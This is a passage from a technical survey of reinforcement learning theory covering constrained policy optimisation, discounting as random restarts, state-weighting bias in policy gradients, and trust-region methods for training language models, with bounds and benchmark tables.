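The obvious way to limit a probability is to give CPO a cost of 1 for each run that exceeds the threshold. When violations are rare, this signal is very noisy. At a true rate of 2%, a batch of 200 runs contains four violations on average, so the estimated rate has a standard error of about half its value. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost instead. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance, ensures that at most a share e of runs exceed a limit ℓ if μ is below ℓ and

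(1/e − 1) · σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

For e = 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, though about two would be enough for a normal distribution. To predict how an update will change σ, the Canary method adds the cost so far to the state and treats the squared total cost as another sum of per-step costs.

Like CPO, Canary has a worst-case bound for each update, but the bound leaves out estimation error and does not apply to recovery steps. The bound limits how far a policy can fail the Cantelli test, but does not directly limit the probability of a high cost. Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with a 2% limit and 30 seeds per task. The table gives the average share of runs over the cost limit in the second half of training, with the number of seeds that met the 2% limit in brackets.

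| Task and cost limit | Canary | CPO with a cost of 1 per violating run | Reward, Canary and CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with an energy budget, 150 | 0.2% (30) | 3.0% (0) | 81 and 203 |
| PointGoal, 100 | 1.1% (26) | 6.0% (0) | 4.0 and 12.1 |
| Icy lake, 5.5 | 1.6% (26) | 4.1% (2) | 0.67 and 0.96 |

Canary gives up a lot of reward for this reliability, but some of its caution is necessary. On the ant task, about two million times as many violations occurred as a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would predict. Canary loses its statistical advantage if most runs have no cost, because the estimates of μ and σ then also depend on a few runs.

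Wagner and colleagues address hard constraints, which permit no cost in any run. Since costs are never negative, this is the same as limiting the average cost to zero. They show that CPO can get stuck under this limit. Suppose an agent can earn a reward only in a room where one action is safe and another is risky, and it has not yet learned to avoid the risky one. CPO's recovery steps reduce the cost by keeping the agent out of the room, and later updates never make it more likely to enter.

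SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, 75% in the main experiments. It mixes the best reward step and the best cost step in whatever proportion meets this requirement. In the two-weight example, when the cost is 2 above the limit, the mixture is 86% cost step, and the predicted return falls by 0.39, compared with 0.57 for CPO. The mixture is simple but not optimal, since another step in the trust region achieves the same cost reduction while lowering the predicted return by only 0.14.

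Wagner and colleagues prove that, for an ideal version with exact returns and finitely many states and actions, the cost never rises from one update to the next. In this version, they also prove that the policies converge to the lowest possible cost and, among policies with that cost, to the highest return. Zero cost is guaranteed only in the limit, not during training. For the practical version, they prove that a small enough step lowers the cost if the gradients are exact.

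They set every competing method's limit to zero and trained five seeds for 20 million steps. In the table, "safe" is the share of episodes with no cost, and the reward counts unsafe episodes as zero.

| Method | Car Circle: safe | Car Circle: reward | Point Goal: safe | Point Goal: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | 97% | 0.54 | 88% | −2.2 |
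| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 11 | 79% | 0.09 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 7.5 | 47% | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 96% | 8.1 | 34% | 2.2 |

On Point Goal, no method came close to meeting the hard constraint. The safest policies learned almost nothing about the task, and nearly a third of SB-TRPO's episodes were unsafe. SB-TRPO's average cost was 18, which would satisfy the usual limit of 25, but the average for its unsafe episodes must have been about 56. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards when deploying such a policy.

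### The newest comparisons

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the Lagrangian price and adds a correction while the policy is over its limit. The total price is

ν + α · excess / ‖b‖²

where ‖b‖ is the length of the cost gradient and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Under the linear prediction, the nearest policy within the limit is a distance excess/‖b‖ away. An excess of 2 with a gradient of length 10 means a distance of 0.2, and the correction adds 0.02α to the price. With a gradient of length 1 the distance is 2 and the correction adds 2α. CSPO therefore pushes harder where the cost responds weakly to changes in the weights.

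Belouadah and colleagues prove that the correction does not change which policies satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. If the objective and the cost are smooth and some policy is strictly within the limit, the algorithm approaches a policy that satisfies these conditions, and the number of updates needed to reach an error of e grows as 1/e⁶. For single updates, they prove only that a small step reduces the excess over the cost limit when that excess is large enough. Unlike CPO, CSPO has no bound on the cost of each policy during training.

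The comparison covered 12 methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. The table shows reward and cost on the four navigation tasks.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 0.85, cost 33.3 | 0.65, cost 34.8 | 0.52, cost 25.8 | 0.70, cost 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.7, cost 27.4 | 23.1, cost 28.3 | 27.7, cost 26.8 | 27.1, cost 24.0 |
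| PointButton | 7.0, cost 25.0 | 6.5, cost 28.9 | 9.1, cost 24.1 | 10.2, cost 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.6, cost 26.9 | 19.3, cost 24.8 | 21.8, cost 22.0 | 23.8, cost 23.7 |

PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than CPO on all four tasks and a higher reward on two. CPO exceeded the limit by about 2 on CarGoal and PointGoal, which is consistent with a steady prediction error. CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, although it used separately chosen values of α for navigation and locomotion. These figures are interquartile means, which exclude the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so they give little information about the worst runs.

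Liu and colleagues report ordinary averages over 500 test episodes per method, again with a limit of 25 and five seeds. CPO's average cost exceeded the limit on six of eight tasks, with a maximum of 61.1 on a hopping robot. They trained each method for only one or three million steps, and CPO was still improving on several tasks when training ended. Their own method, SGPC, is Lagrangian and also trains the policy towards nearby actions with lower predicted costs. It reuses old data, which favours it when training is short. Both versions of SGPC kept their average cost within the limit on all eight tasks.

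Their results also show that a simple Lagrangian method can be erratic. On the hopping robot, TD3-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on cost to an algorithm that reuses old data, had an average cost of 73 with a limit of 25, 7 with a limit of 15, and 390 with a limit of 5.

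## Discounting and resets as substitutes for ergodicity

The discounted bounds behind TRPO and CPO hold for any finite Markov chain, even one that gets permanently stuck in a bad state. A long-run average is harder to bound because it can depend entirely on where the chain gets stuck. Discounting avoids this problem because it has the same mathematical effect as sending the agent back to the start at random times.

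### Discounting as a random restart

At each step, a restart chain follows the Markov chain of a fixed policy with probability γ and jumps to a state drawn from the starting distribution μ with probability 1 − γ. Its stationary distribution is the policy's discounted visitation distribution d, a fact that Dai and Gluzman (2021) use in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*.

The proof takes one line. Multiplying both sides of the earlier formula d = (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹μ by I − γP and rearranging gives

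d = γPd + (1 − γ)μ

The right-hand side applies one step of the restart chain to d, so that step leaves d unchanged. More intuitively, far into the run, the last restart happened t steps ago with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, and the chain has followed the policy since then. Averaging over t gives the definition of d.

The restart chain has exactly one recurrent class, whatever the original chain is like, because every state leads back to μ. It is also aperiodic, because a chain in a starting state can restart in that same state. States that the agent can't reach from the start remain transient, so the restart chain need not be ergodic, but it always has a single stationary distribution and converges to it. If two copies of the chain begin in different states but restart at the same times and in the same states, they can move together from the first restart onwards. Their distributions are therefore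 at most γᵗ apart in TV distance after t steps. At γ = 0.99, a restart happens every 100 steps on average.

The scaled return (1 − γ)·J(π) is therefore the average reward of the restart chain. In the earlier trap, the policy σ earns 1 in state X and then −1 per step in state Y, so its long-run average reward without restarts is −1. With restarts at γ = 0.99, it spends 1% of its time in X and 99% in Y, and its average reward is −0.98, which is (1 − γ) times its return of −98. The restarts exist only in the calculation, so a real agent that enters Y stays there.

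### The old bound fails as γ approaches 1

Multiplying the bound that CPO uses by 1 − γ gives

(1 − γ) · [J(π′) − J(π)] ≥ Σₛ d(s) · [ A(s,π′) − 2γε′/(1 − γ) · TV(s) ]

If every policy's chain has a single recurrent class, the left-hand side tends to the difference in average reward as γ approaches 1. The advantages on the right also have finite limits, but the factor 1/(1 − γ) grows without bound. Zhang and Ross proved that the right-hand side and TRPO's bound both go to minus infinity.

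Suppose the careful operator from the first section starts to work fast one step in a hundred. The scaled return then rises by about 0.005 for any γ between 0.9 and 1. At γ = 0.9 the bound guarantees nearly all of this gain, but it weakens quickly as γ approaches 1. It allows a loss of 0.005 at γ = 0.99, 0.095 at 0.999, and 0.995 at 0.9999, which is almost all of the careful operator's scaled return.

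Dai and Gluzman point out that this is awkward for TRPO and its relatives, which perform best with γ close to 1.

### A bound that takes mixing into account

The factor 1/(1 − γ) inside the brackets comes from how the original proof bounds the shift in visits. The matrix (I − γP′)⁻¹ carries the disturbance (P′ − P)d through all later steps, and the proof assumes that only discounting shrinks it. However, the disturbance adds as much probability to some states as it removes from others, so its entries sum to zero. As the chain mixes, the surplus and the shortfall spread over the same states and cancel.

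Dai and Gluzman measure what is left with an ergodicity coefficient, a tool from the theory of perturbed Markov chains. For discounted problems it can be written as

τ = the largest value of Σₛ |y(s)|, where y = (I − γP′)⁻¹x

The maximum is over all vectors x whose entries sum to zero and whose absolute values sum to 1. Replacing 1/(1 − γ) inside the brackets with τ gives the refined bound:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) · [ A(s,π′) − 2γε′τ · TV(s) ]

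The outer 1/(1 − γ) remains because J is a total over many steps. Since τ is at most 1/(1 − γ), the refined bound is never weaker than the old one. Dai and Gluzman assume that every policy's chain has one recurrent class, but for γ below 1 the argument above works without this assumption. The assumption matters as γ approaches 1, where it keeps τ finite. For irreducible, aperiodic chains, they also show that no smaller factor can bound the shift in visits by the size of the disturbance for every possible old chain.

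The eigenvalues of P′ give an estimate of τ. One eigenvalue is always 1. The others, λ₂ to λₙ for a chain with n states, describe how fast differences between distributions die out, and restarts multiply each of them by γ. The estimate is

τ ≤ Σᵢ 1/(1 − γλᵢ) ≤ (n − 1)/(1 − γ|λ₂|)

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n and λ₂ has the largest absolute value among these eigenvalues. The second estimate is often useless for large problems. With 1,001 states, γ = 0.99 and |λ₂| = 0.5, it is about 1,980, although τ cannot exceed 100.

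Another estimate by Dai and Gluzman does not depend on the number of states. Suppose that, from any state, the probability of being in state s after k steps is at least b·μ(s), for some constant b above zero. Then

τ ≤ 2k / (1 − γ + γᵏb)

Under this condition, every k steps the chain behaves with probability b as if it had restarted from the starting distribution. With k = 10, b = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the estimate is 43. These natural restarts can therefore replace the artificial ones that discounting introduces.

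### A machine that breaks down

The example of a machine that can break shows what τ depends on. The machine is either working, with a reward of 1 per step, or broken, with a reward of 0. A working machine breaks with probability p per step under the policy, and repair of a broken machine succeeds with probability q per step.

With two states, any disturbance that sums to zero adds some probability to one state and takes it from the other. Each step multiplies the disturbance by 1 − p − q, which is also the chain's second eigenvalue. Adding up the discounted remainders gives the exact coefficient:

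τ = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p − q))

The table compares fast and slow repair for a policy that breaks the machine once in a thousand working steps (p = 0.001).

| Discount factor γ | τ with fast repair (q = 0.1) | τ with slow repair (q = 0.001) | Old factor 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 83 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.8 | 334 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 9.9 | 476 | 10,000 |

With fast repair, the effects of a breakdown last about ten steps, so a longer planning horizon hardly changes the coefficient. With slow repair, the effects outlast the horizon at γ = 0.99, and the refined bound is only slightly better than the old one. If a working machine never broke and nobody could repair a broken one, τ would be exactly 1/(1 − γ), the factor that applies when we assume nothing about mixing.

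The difference affects how far a policy can safely move. In the earlier mixture example, the old bound guaranteed an improvement for mixing weights up to 0.5%. That limit rises to 5.6% if τ is at most 9.1 for every candidate policy, but only to 0.6% if τ can be as high as 83.

However, τ is a property of the new policy's chain, which nobody has run yet. The old policy's data might be enough to estimate how long repairs take, but not how the machine behaves in states that only the new policy reaches. The refined bound explains why a γ close to 1 can be safe in a fast-mixing problem, but an algorithm can use the bound to set step sizes only with outside knowledge of how every candidate policy mixes.

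### Resets in training

Most training runs also include real resets. An episode may end when the agent reaches its goal or fails, and the next begins from the starting distribution. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, for example, an episode ended when the hopping robot fell over.

In the mathematics, an episode ends in a terminal state that has no exit and pays nothing. If every policy reaches this state eventually, every long-run average reward is zero. A total over the episode is more informative, and it is finite without discounting if episodes have a finite expected length. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved a version of TRPO's bound for this case:

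J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4·A_max·T² · (largest KL divergence in any state)

Here J and L are undiscounted, and T is the largest expected episode length over all permitted policies and starting states. T replaces 1/(1 − γ), the mean time between imaginary restarts. The proof needs neither discounting nor ergodicity, but the coefficient is very large for long episodes. With T = 1,000, it is 4,000,000·A_max, about a hundred times TRPO's coefficient at γ = 0.99.

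A time limit ensures that episodes end whatever the policy does. Schulman and colleagues simulated paths of 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, later steps carry only 0.004% of the total discounted weight, so stopping there barely changes the discounted return. Without discounting, the limit changes the task, because a robot with one step left faces a different future from a robot in the same position with 900 left. Zhang and colleagues therefore included the time step in the state to keep the process Markov.

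Resets can also turn separate episodes into one continuing run. When Zhang and Ross trained simulated robots for long-run average reward, they penalised each fall by 100 and continued the run from a random starting state. The results depended little on the size of the penalty. Falling no longer ends the run, so the average-reward theory applies to more policies. But the reset happens only after a fall, so it does not connect the states of a policy that gets stuck without falling.

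The "vine" version of TRPO needs a more powerful reset, to chosen states along a path. For the hopper and the walker, Schulman and colleagues ran four branches of 100 steps from each chosen state. The policy has already visited the chosen states, and only the branches can reach new ones, so these resets don't provide the coverage that Shani and colleagues' method gets by restarting from a broad distribution. A physical robot cannot jump to an arbitrary state, so the single-path version is the practical choice there.

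### The missing weight on later states

The theorems weight a state at step t by γᵗ, because the surrogate averages over the discounted visitation distribution. Common implementations compute discounted advantages but weight every state in the batch equally. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the first 100 steps therefore get 10% of the weight instead of 63%, and the last 500 get half instead of less than 1%.

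*Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) drew attention to this omission in methods that combine the natural gradient with a learned value function. One correct alternative is to make the imaginary restarts real by ending each run with probability 1 − γ after every step and using the remaining data without discounting. At γ = 0.99, this would discard about 90% of a 1,000-step run. Thomas derived algorithms that keep all the data and weight them by γᵗ, but considered them impractical and recommended them only when the discounted return is the actual goal. Thomas also proved that, for some continuing problems, the uncorrected methods follow the natural gradient of the average reward. According to Zhang and colleagues, this result relies on the strong assumption that the policy does not affect the distribution of states.

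Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, showed that without the weight the update may not be the gradient of any function. In their example, an agent first continues with probability u or stops. If it continues, it receives a reward of 1 with probability v. Its discounted return is γuv and its undiscounted return is uv. Without the weight, the update changes u in proportion to γv, which matches the gradient of the discounted return, but changes v in proportion to u, which matches the gradient of the undiscounted return. When γ is below 1, no single function has both as its partial derivatives.

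They also constructed a case in which the uncorrected update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent makes two decisions, with the same probability of choosing action 1 each time, and γ is 0. Action 1 earns 1 at the first decision and loses 2 at the second, but then leads to a reward of 100. Action 2 has the opposite effects, so action 1 is better both immediately and in total. The uncorrected update uses only immediate rewards and weights the two decisions equally, so the loss of 2 outweighs the gain of 1 and the agent learns to choose action 2. The correct weighting counts only the first decision, so the agent learns to choose action 1. Nota and Thomas say that similar failures can occur at γ = 0.99 if the task is long enough. The example depends on both decisions sharing one parameter, but states also share parameters in a neural network.

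Nota and Thomas reviewed all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library, including TRPO and PPO. All eight omitted the discount weight on states, and only one of the original papers mentioned it. In their October 2026 revision, they note that their theorem does not rule out surrogates like TRPO's, which have a gradient because they hold the data and advantages fixed during an update. But the improvement bound applies to a surrogate with discounted state weights, and common code maximises one with different weights.

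### When the omission is harmless

Restoring the γᵗ weight often makes results worse. Zhang and colleagues compared standard PPO with a version that includes γᵗ on 12 combinations of robot and discount factor, with 30 runs each. Standard PPO did better on eight, even when they measured the discounted return. They suspected that data from later steps help the network learn useful features. To test this, they added a second output to the network that learned from the later steps but never controlled the robot. With this addition, the γᵗ version improved in all eight of those cases and roughly matched standard PPO in five.

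Zhang and colleagues then reversed the sign of the reward from the point where γᵗ falls below 0.05, which is step 59 at γ = 0.95. Training on later steps then favoured the wrong behaviour, and standard PPO did much worse than the corrected version on 10 of the 12 tasks. Weighting all steps equally therefore works well when good behaviour is similar early and late in an episode. It is also correct if the goal is the undiscounted total, as it usually is in benchmarks. In that case the bias comes from discounting the advantages, but they found that some discounting still gave the best results.

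Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, give conditions under which the omission does little harm. If the policy is a table with separate parameters for each state, and every state is a possible start, exact updates without the weight still reach the best return. This doesn't contradict the example of Nota and Thomas, in which two decisions share a parameter. For more general policies, Wang and colleagues bound the gap between the discounted and undiscounted visitation distributions. In a continuing task,

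TV(discounted, undiscounted) ≤ D(1 − γ)/(1 − βγ)

where D and β describe how fast the chains mix: after t steps, every policy's chain is within Dβᵗ of its stationary distribution. The gap shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, but the proof assumes that every policy's chain is ergodic. TRPO's theorem does not need ergodicity, yet this justification for the way people usually implement TRPO does.

The machine shows why mixing matters here. Suppose it starts out working, with p = 0.001 and γ = 0.99. With fast repair, it works 99% of the time both under the theorem's distribution and in data from one very long run. With slow repair, it works 92% of the time under the theorem's distribution but only 50% of the time in the long-run data. An algorithm trained on those data would give the broken state six times the weight it has in the theorem's distribution.

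For episodic tasks, Wang and colleagues replace ergodicity with the assumption that every policy eventually reaches the end of an episode. Their bound on the gap, measured in total variation (TV) distance, grows with episode length. With a fixed length of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the bound is at least 10, although TV distance cannot exceed 1. If the state includes the time step, the actual distance is 0.67.

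## Trust regions in the training of language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which makes writing a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. The policy is the model's probability for each possible next token. When the answer ends, a program or another model scores it, and this score is usually the only reward.

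Each token lengthens the text, so no state can occur twice within an answer. The next answer starts from a prompt, and these resets join the answers into one endless chain with a single recurrent class, much as random restarts do in discounted problems. A bad token can spoil the rest of one answer but not the next one, so the theory needs no ergodicity assumption. The difficulty is that answers can run to thousands of tokens, and each token influences all the later ones.

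### Answer length replaces the discount horizon

The bounds behind TRPO and CPO have (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so they are undefined at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models. A smaller γ would discount the reward for a long answer to almost zero.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived bounds for undiscounted answers of at most T tokens. Let π be the policy that wrote the answers and π′ the new one, and let wₜ be the ratio of their probabilities for the token at position t. The new policy's expected score is the old policy's average of R·w₁·w₂·…·w_T, where R is the score of an answer. The surrogate replaces this product with a sum, which gives a predicted gain of

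G = E[ R · Σₜ (wₜ − 1) ], with answers drawn from π

For a two-token answer, w₁w₂ − 1 equals (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + (w₁ − 1)(w₂ − 1). The surrogate keeps the first two terms and drops the third, which matters only if both probabilities change. An answer of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 such pairs. If D is the largest TV distance between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context, and ξ is the largest absolute score, then

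J(π′) − J(π) ≥ G − 2ξT(T − 1) · D²

As in the earlier bound for undiscounted episodes, the length T replaces 1/(1 − γ). The average size of wₜ − 1 at token position t is twice the TV distance at that position, so it is at most 2D. The remaining T − t tokens can shift the distribution of the rest of the answer by a TV distance of at most (T − t)D. Position t therefore contributes at most 4ξ(T − t)D² to the error, and summing over all positions gives the penalty.

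A second bound uses S, the expected sum of the TV distances at all the tokens of an answer written by π:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ G − 4ξS

Qi and colleagues prefer this bound for long answers because it avoids the factor T², but it can never guarantee an improvement. Each token contributes to G at most 2ξ times its TV distance, so G is at most 2ξS, which is half the penalty. The first bound can guarantee an improvement, but only if D is below 1/(T − 1). For an answer of 4,096 tokens, the TV distance must be below 0.00024 in every context.

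### Clipping ratios or limiting probability shifts

Training usually uses PPO or its variant GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt and so needs no learned value function. Both clip the ratio wₜ. The TV distance is half the average of |w − 1| over all possible tokens, but clipping depends only on the ratio for the sampled token. Qi and colleagues argue that this single value is a poor guide to the distance when the vocabulary is large and most tokens are rare.

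Suppose a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so clipping blocks any further increase, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If a common token instead falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, although 19% of the probability has moved.

The alternative, DPPO, drops a token's update only if it would push the ratio further from 1 and the two next-token distributions are already too far apart. Comparing full distributions takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the change in the chosen token's probability, which is never more than the TV distance. A version that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well.

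Qi and colleagues first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. DPPO came close, but methods without a trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate. To find the cause, the researchers took one of the unstable methods and blocked only those updates that, after a bad answer, had lowered a chosen token's probability by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, but blocking them kept training stable. When the threshold was 0.8 instead, training was still unstable.

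DPPO also worked outside mathematics. A four-billion-parameter model trained with DPPO on another model's ratings won 80.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following that adjusts for answer length.

*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO is still inconsistent, because it measures distance over the vocabulary but judges the direction of an update from the chosen token alone. An update can move that token's ratio away from 1 and still bring the two distributions closer together. To fix this, the paper proposes predicting how the update will change the overall distance.

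### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The two policies can differ even before the first update. One program, the sampler, writes the answers quickly, and another, the trainer, computes the gradients. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why the two programs' probabilities differ. The programs round numbers differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, a small rounding difference can change which ones it uses. The sampler may also have older weights than the trainer.

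Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much rounding and routing make token probabilities differ between training and inference. In an ordinary model the differences stayed close to zero, but in a mixture-of-experts model a few tokens had very large ones. Weighting each token by the exact ratio of the two probabilities would remove the bias in the next-token probabilities, but because of those few tokens, it would make the bound on the gradient's squared error more than twenty times as large.

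Sampling with old weights can do more damage. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared refreshing the sampler's weights after every update with refreshing them after every eight. The benchmark score stayed near 0.30 with frequent refreshes, but with infrequent ones it peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. To fix this, they narrowed PPO's clipping range for tokens with unusually large mismatches. With this change and a technique that makes the sampling and training programs use the same subnetworks, the model scored 34.8% on a mathematics competition with infrequent refreshes and 35.8% with frequent ones.

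Because of the mismatch, it also matters where the trust region is centred. Many implementations recompute the old policy's probabilities with the trainer and limit the distance from those. Qi and colleagues found that this made training collapse, even with DPPO. Training stayed stable when they centred the region on the sampler's original probabilities, and skipping the recomputation can save about 25% of the training compute.

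Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) provide some support for this in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They split the mismatch into a part due to rounding, which stays roughly constant, and a part due to old weights, which grows because each biased update widens the gap for the next. In one test the sampler kept its initial weights for all 40 updates. PPO, with its trust region centred on the trainer's latest policy, ended 699 times as far from normal training, measured by KL divergence, as two normal runs are from each other. Their method, which centres the trust region on the sampler's weights, ended only 1.9 times as far. It also corrects for rounding and can refresh the sampler, so the centre of the trust region may not explain the whole difference.

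### Dropping whole answers

Clipping can fail badly when the sampler and the trainer compute different probabilities for the same token. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. PPO doesn't clip this ratio when the answer has a negative advantage, so a numerical error can produce a huge gradient.

Removing that token from the loss removes its gradient but doesn't bring the two policies closer together. The token also stays in the context for every later token. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore propose trust region masking (TRM), which drops the whole answer. TRM-Max drops an answer if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold, and TRM-Avg drops it if the average over its tokens is too high.

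They also derive tighter bounds. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the KL divergence is at most k in every context. The earlier penalty then becomes T(T − 1)k. Its derivation adds up TV distances token by token, so the possible shift after t tokens grows in proportion to t. Adding up KL divergences first and then applying Pinsker's inequality limits the shift to √(tk/2), which grows much more slowly. For T up to 2/k, the error is then at most

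(4/3) · T^1.5 · k

With k = 0.0001 and T = 4,096, this reduces the bound from 1,677 to 35. Li, Liu and colleagues reduce it to 4.1 with further assumptions about the divergence over whole answers. They call the resulting guarantee non-vacuous, but 4.1 is still larger than 1, the most that an expected score between 0 and 1 can change.

The divergence in real training can be larger. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (*FlashREINFORCE*, 2026) trained a model on answers generated with weights about four updates old and measured an average KL divergence of 0.0007 to 0.0009 per token. Their measure treats all tokens other than the chosen one as a single group, so the true divergence is at least as high. The table uses k = 0.0007.

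| Answer length T | Original error bound | Tighter error bound | Largest possible change in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 699 | 29 | 0.59 |
| 4,096 | 11,700 | 235 | 1 |
| 16,384 | 188,000 | 1,155 | 1 |

The last column comes from a simpler argument. The expected score cannot change by more than the TV distance between the two policies' distributions over whole answers, which is at most √(Tk/2). This bound limits how far the score can fall but doesn't guarantee that it rises. At k = 0.0007, the bound is uninformative for answers longer than about 2,900 tokens.

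The tighter error bound can guarantee an improvement only for answers of up to about 400 tokens. Beyond that length, it exceeds the largest gain the surrogate could predict. Recent experiments allow answers of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, so none of these bounds guarantees improvement at those lengths at the measured divergence. The error bounds in the table are also optimistic, because they use a measured average for k, which should be the maximum over all contexts. The TRM-Max experiments used a threshold of 0.05, for which the tighter error bound is about 2,600 at 4,096 tokens.

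Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that dropping answers does not supply the missing guarantee either. The bound applies only if every reachable context meets the KL limit, and in that case TRM-Max drops nothing. They recommend treating the share of accepted answers as a warning sign and keeping it above 70%. A separate bound allows for dropped answers but subtracts their share from the guaranteed gain, so dropping 30% lowers that gain by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, before any other penalty.

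TRM-Max is also biased against long answers, since every extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, 66% of answers with 4,096 tokens are kept, but only 19% of those with 16,384.

In experiments on an eight-billion-parameter model, both versions of TRM kept training stable, while PPO's clipping widened the gap between sampler and trainer. When the thresholds were doubled, each version failed on its own, but combining their tests worked.

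### Stricter limits on early tokens

The proof of the first bound multiplies the effect of a change at position t by the number of tokens still to come, T − t. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this factor to set limits that depend on position. Its method, CPPO, drops single tokens as DPPO does, but allows the last token to shift 25% further than the first.

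CPPO also sets a budget for the average shift over the tokens so far. For one model, the limit on the first token was a TV distance of 0.15 and the budget was an average of 0.015. If the first 100 tokens have shifted by an average of 0.016, their total shift is 0.1 over budget, and the limit for the next token falls from 0.15 to about 0.05. As in DPPO, updates that move the chosen token's ratio back towards 1 are always allowed.

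If every token stays within these limits, the penalty in the improvement bound is an eighth of the penalty under a uniform limit of 0.15. For 8,000 tokens and scores between 0 and 1, it falls from about 2.9 million to 360,000. The theory helps to explain the design, but the penalty is still far too large for the bound to guarantee improvement in practice.

Mao and colleagues trained four models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on problems from three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. Before this, the "base" models had been trained only to predict text. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts.

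| Method | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion, base | 8 billion, base | 30 billion, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| TRM-Max | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| TRM-Avg | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO and DPPO used the same distance measure and the same basic threshold, so the comparison is fairly direct. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the position-dependent limits and the budget each improved on DPPO when used alone. Assigning the same limits to random positions worked less well, which suggests that their order matters and not just their variety. However, each figure is the best score during a fixed period of training, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

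TRM-Max did worst on the largest model, which was also the only one with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. This is consistent with its bias against long answers, but Mao and colleagues took its threshold from the original paper, and a different threshold might have worked better.

### Tokens or whole answers

The three proposals differ in how they handle a large shift. DPPO drops the token's update and keeps the rest of the answer. TRM treats the whole answer as unreliable and drops it. CPPO keeps the answer but becomes stricter as shifts accumulate. The theory does not show which approach is best, because dropping a token or an answer leaves the two policies as far apart as before. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, DPPO and TRM-Avg scored within 1.4 points of each other on all four models.

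Another approach drops whole answers without using probability ratios. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) selects which answers to drop by the average log-probability of their tokens under the current policy, because answers with extreme averages are the most sensitive to updates. Training was about as stable as with GRPO.

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues compared dropping whole answers with dropping single tokens, using a KL threshold of 0.001 for both. When they dropped answers whose average KL exceeded the threshold, training remained stable for 2,160 updates. When they dropped single tokens that exceeded it, accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 51.9% to 26.3% by update 1,237. This supports dropping whole answers, but it is not a fair test of DPPO, because a threshold that suits an average is very strict for a single token,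 and because the token version also dropped updates that would have brought the policies closer together, many of which DPPO keeps.

A longer experiment compared training with and without the test on whole answers. After about 5,900 updates, accuracy was 33.7% with the test and 30.6% without it. Accuracy without the test had stopped improving after about 4,000 updates, so a much shorter experiment could have missed the difference.

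## Long-run average reward: guarantees that need ergodicity

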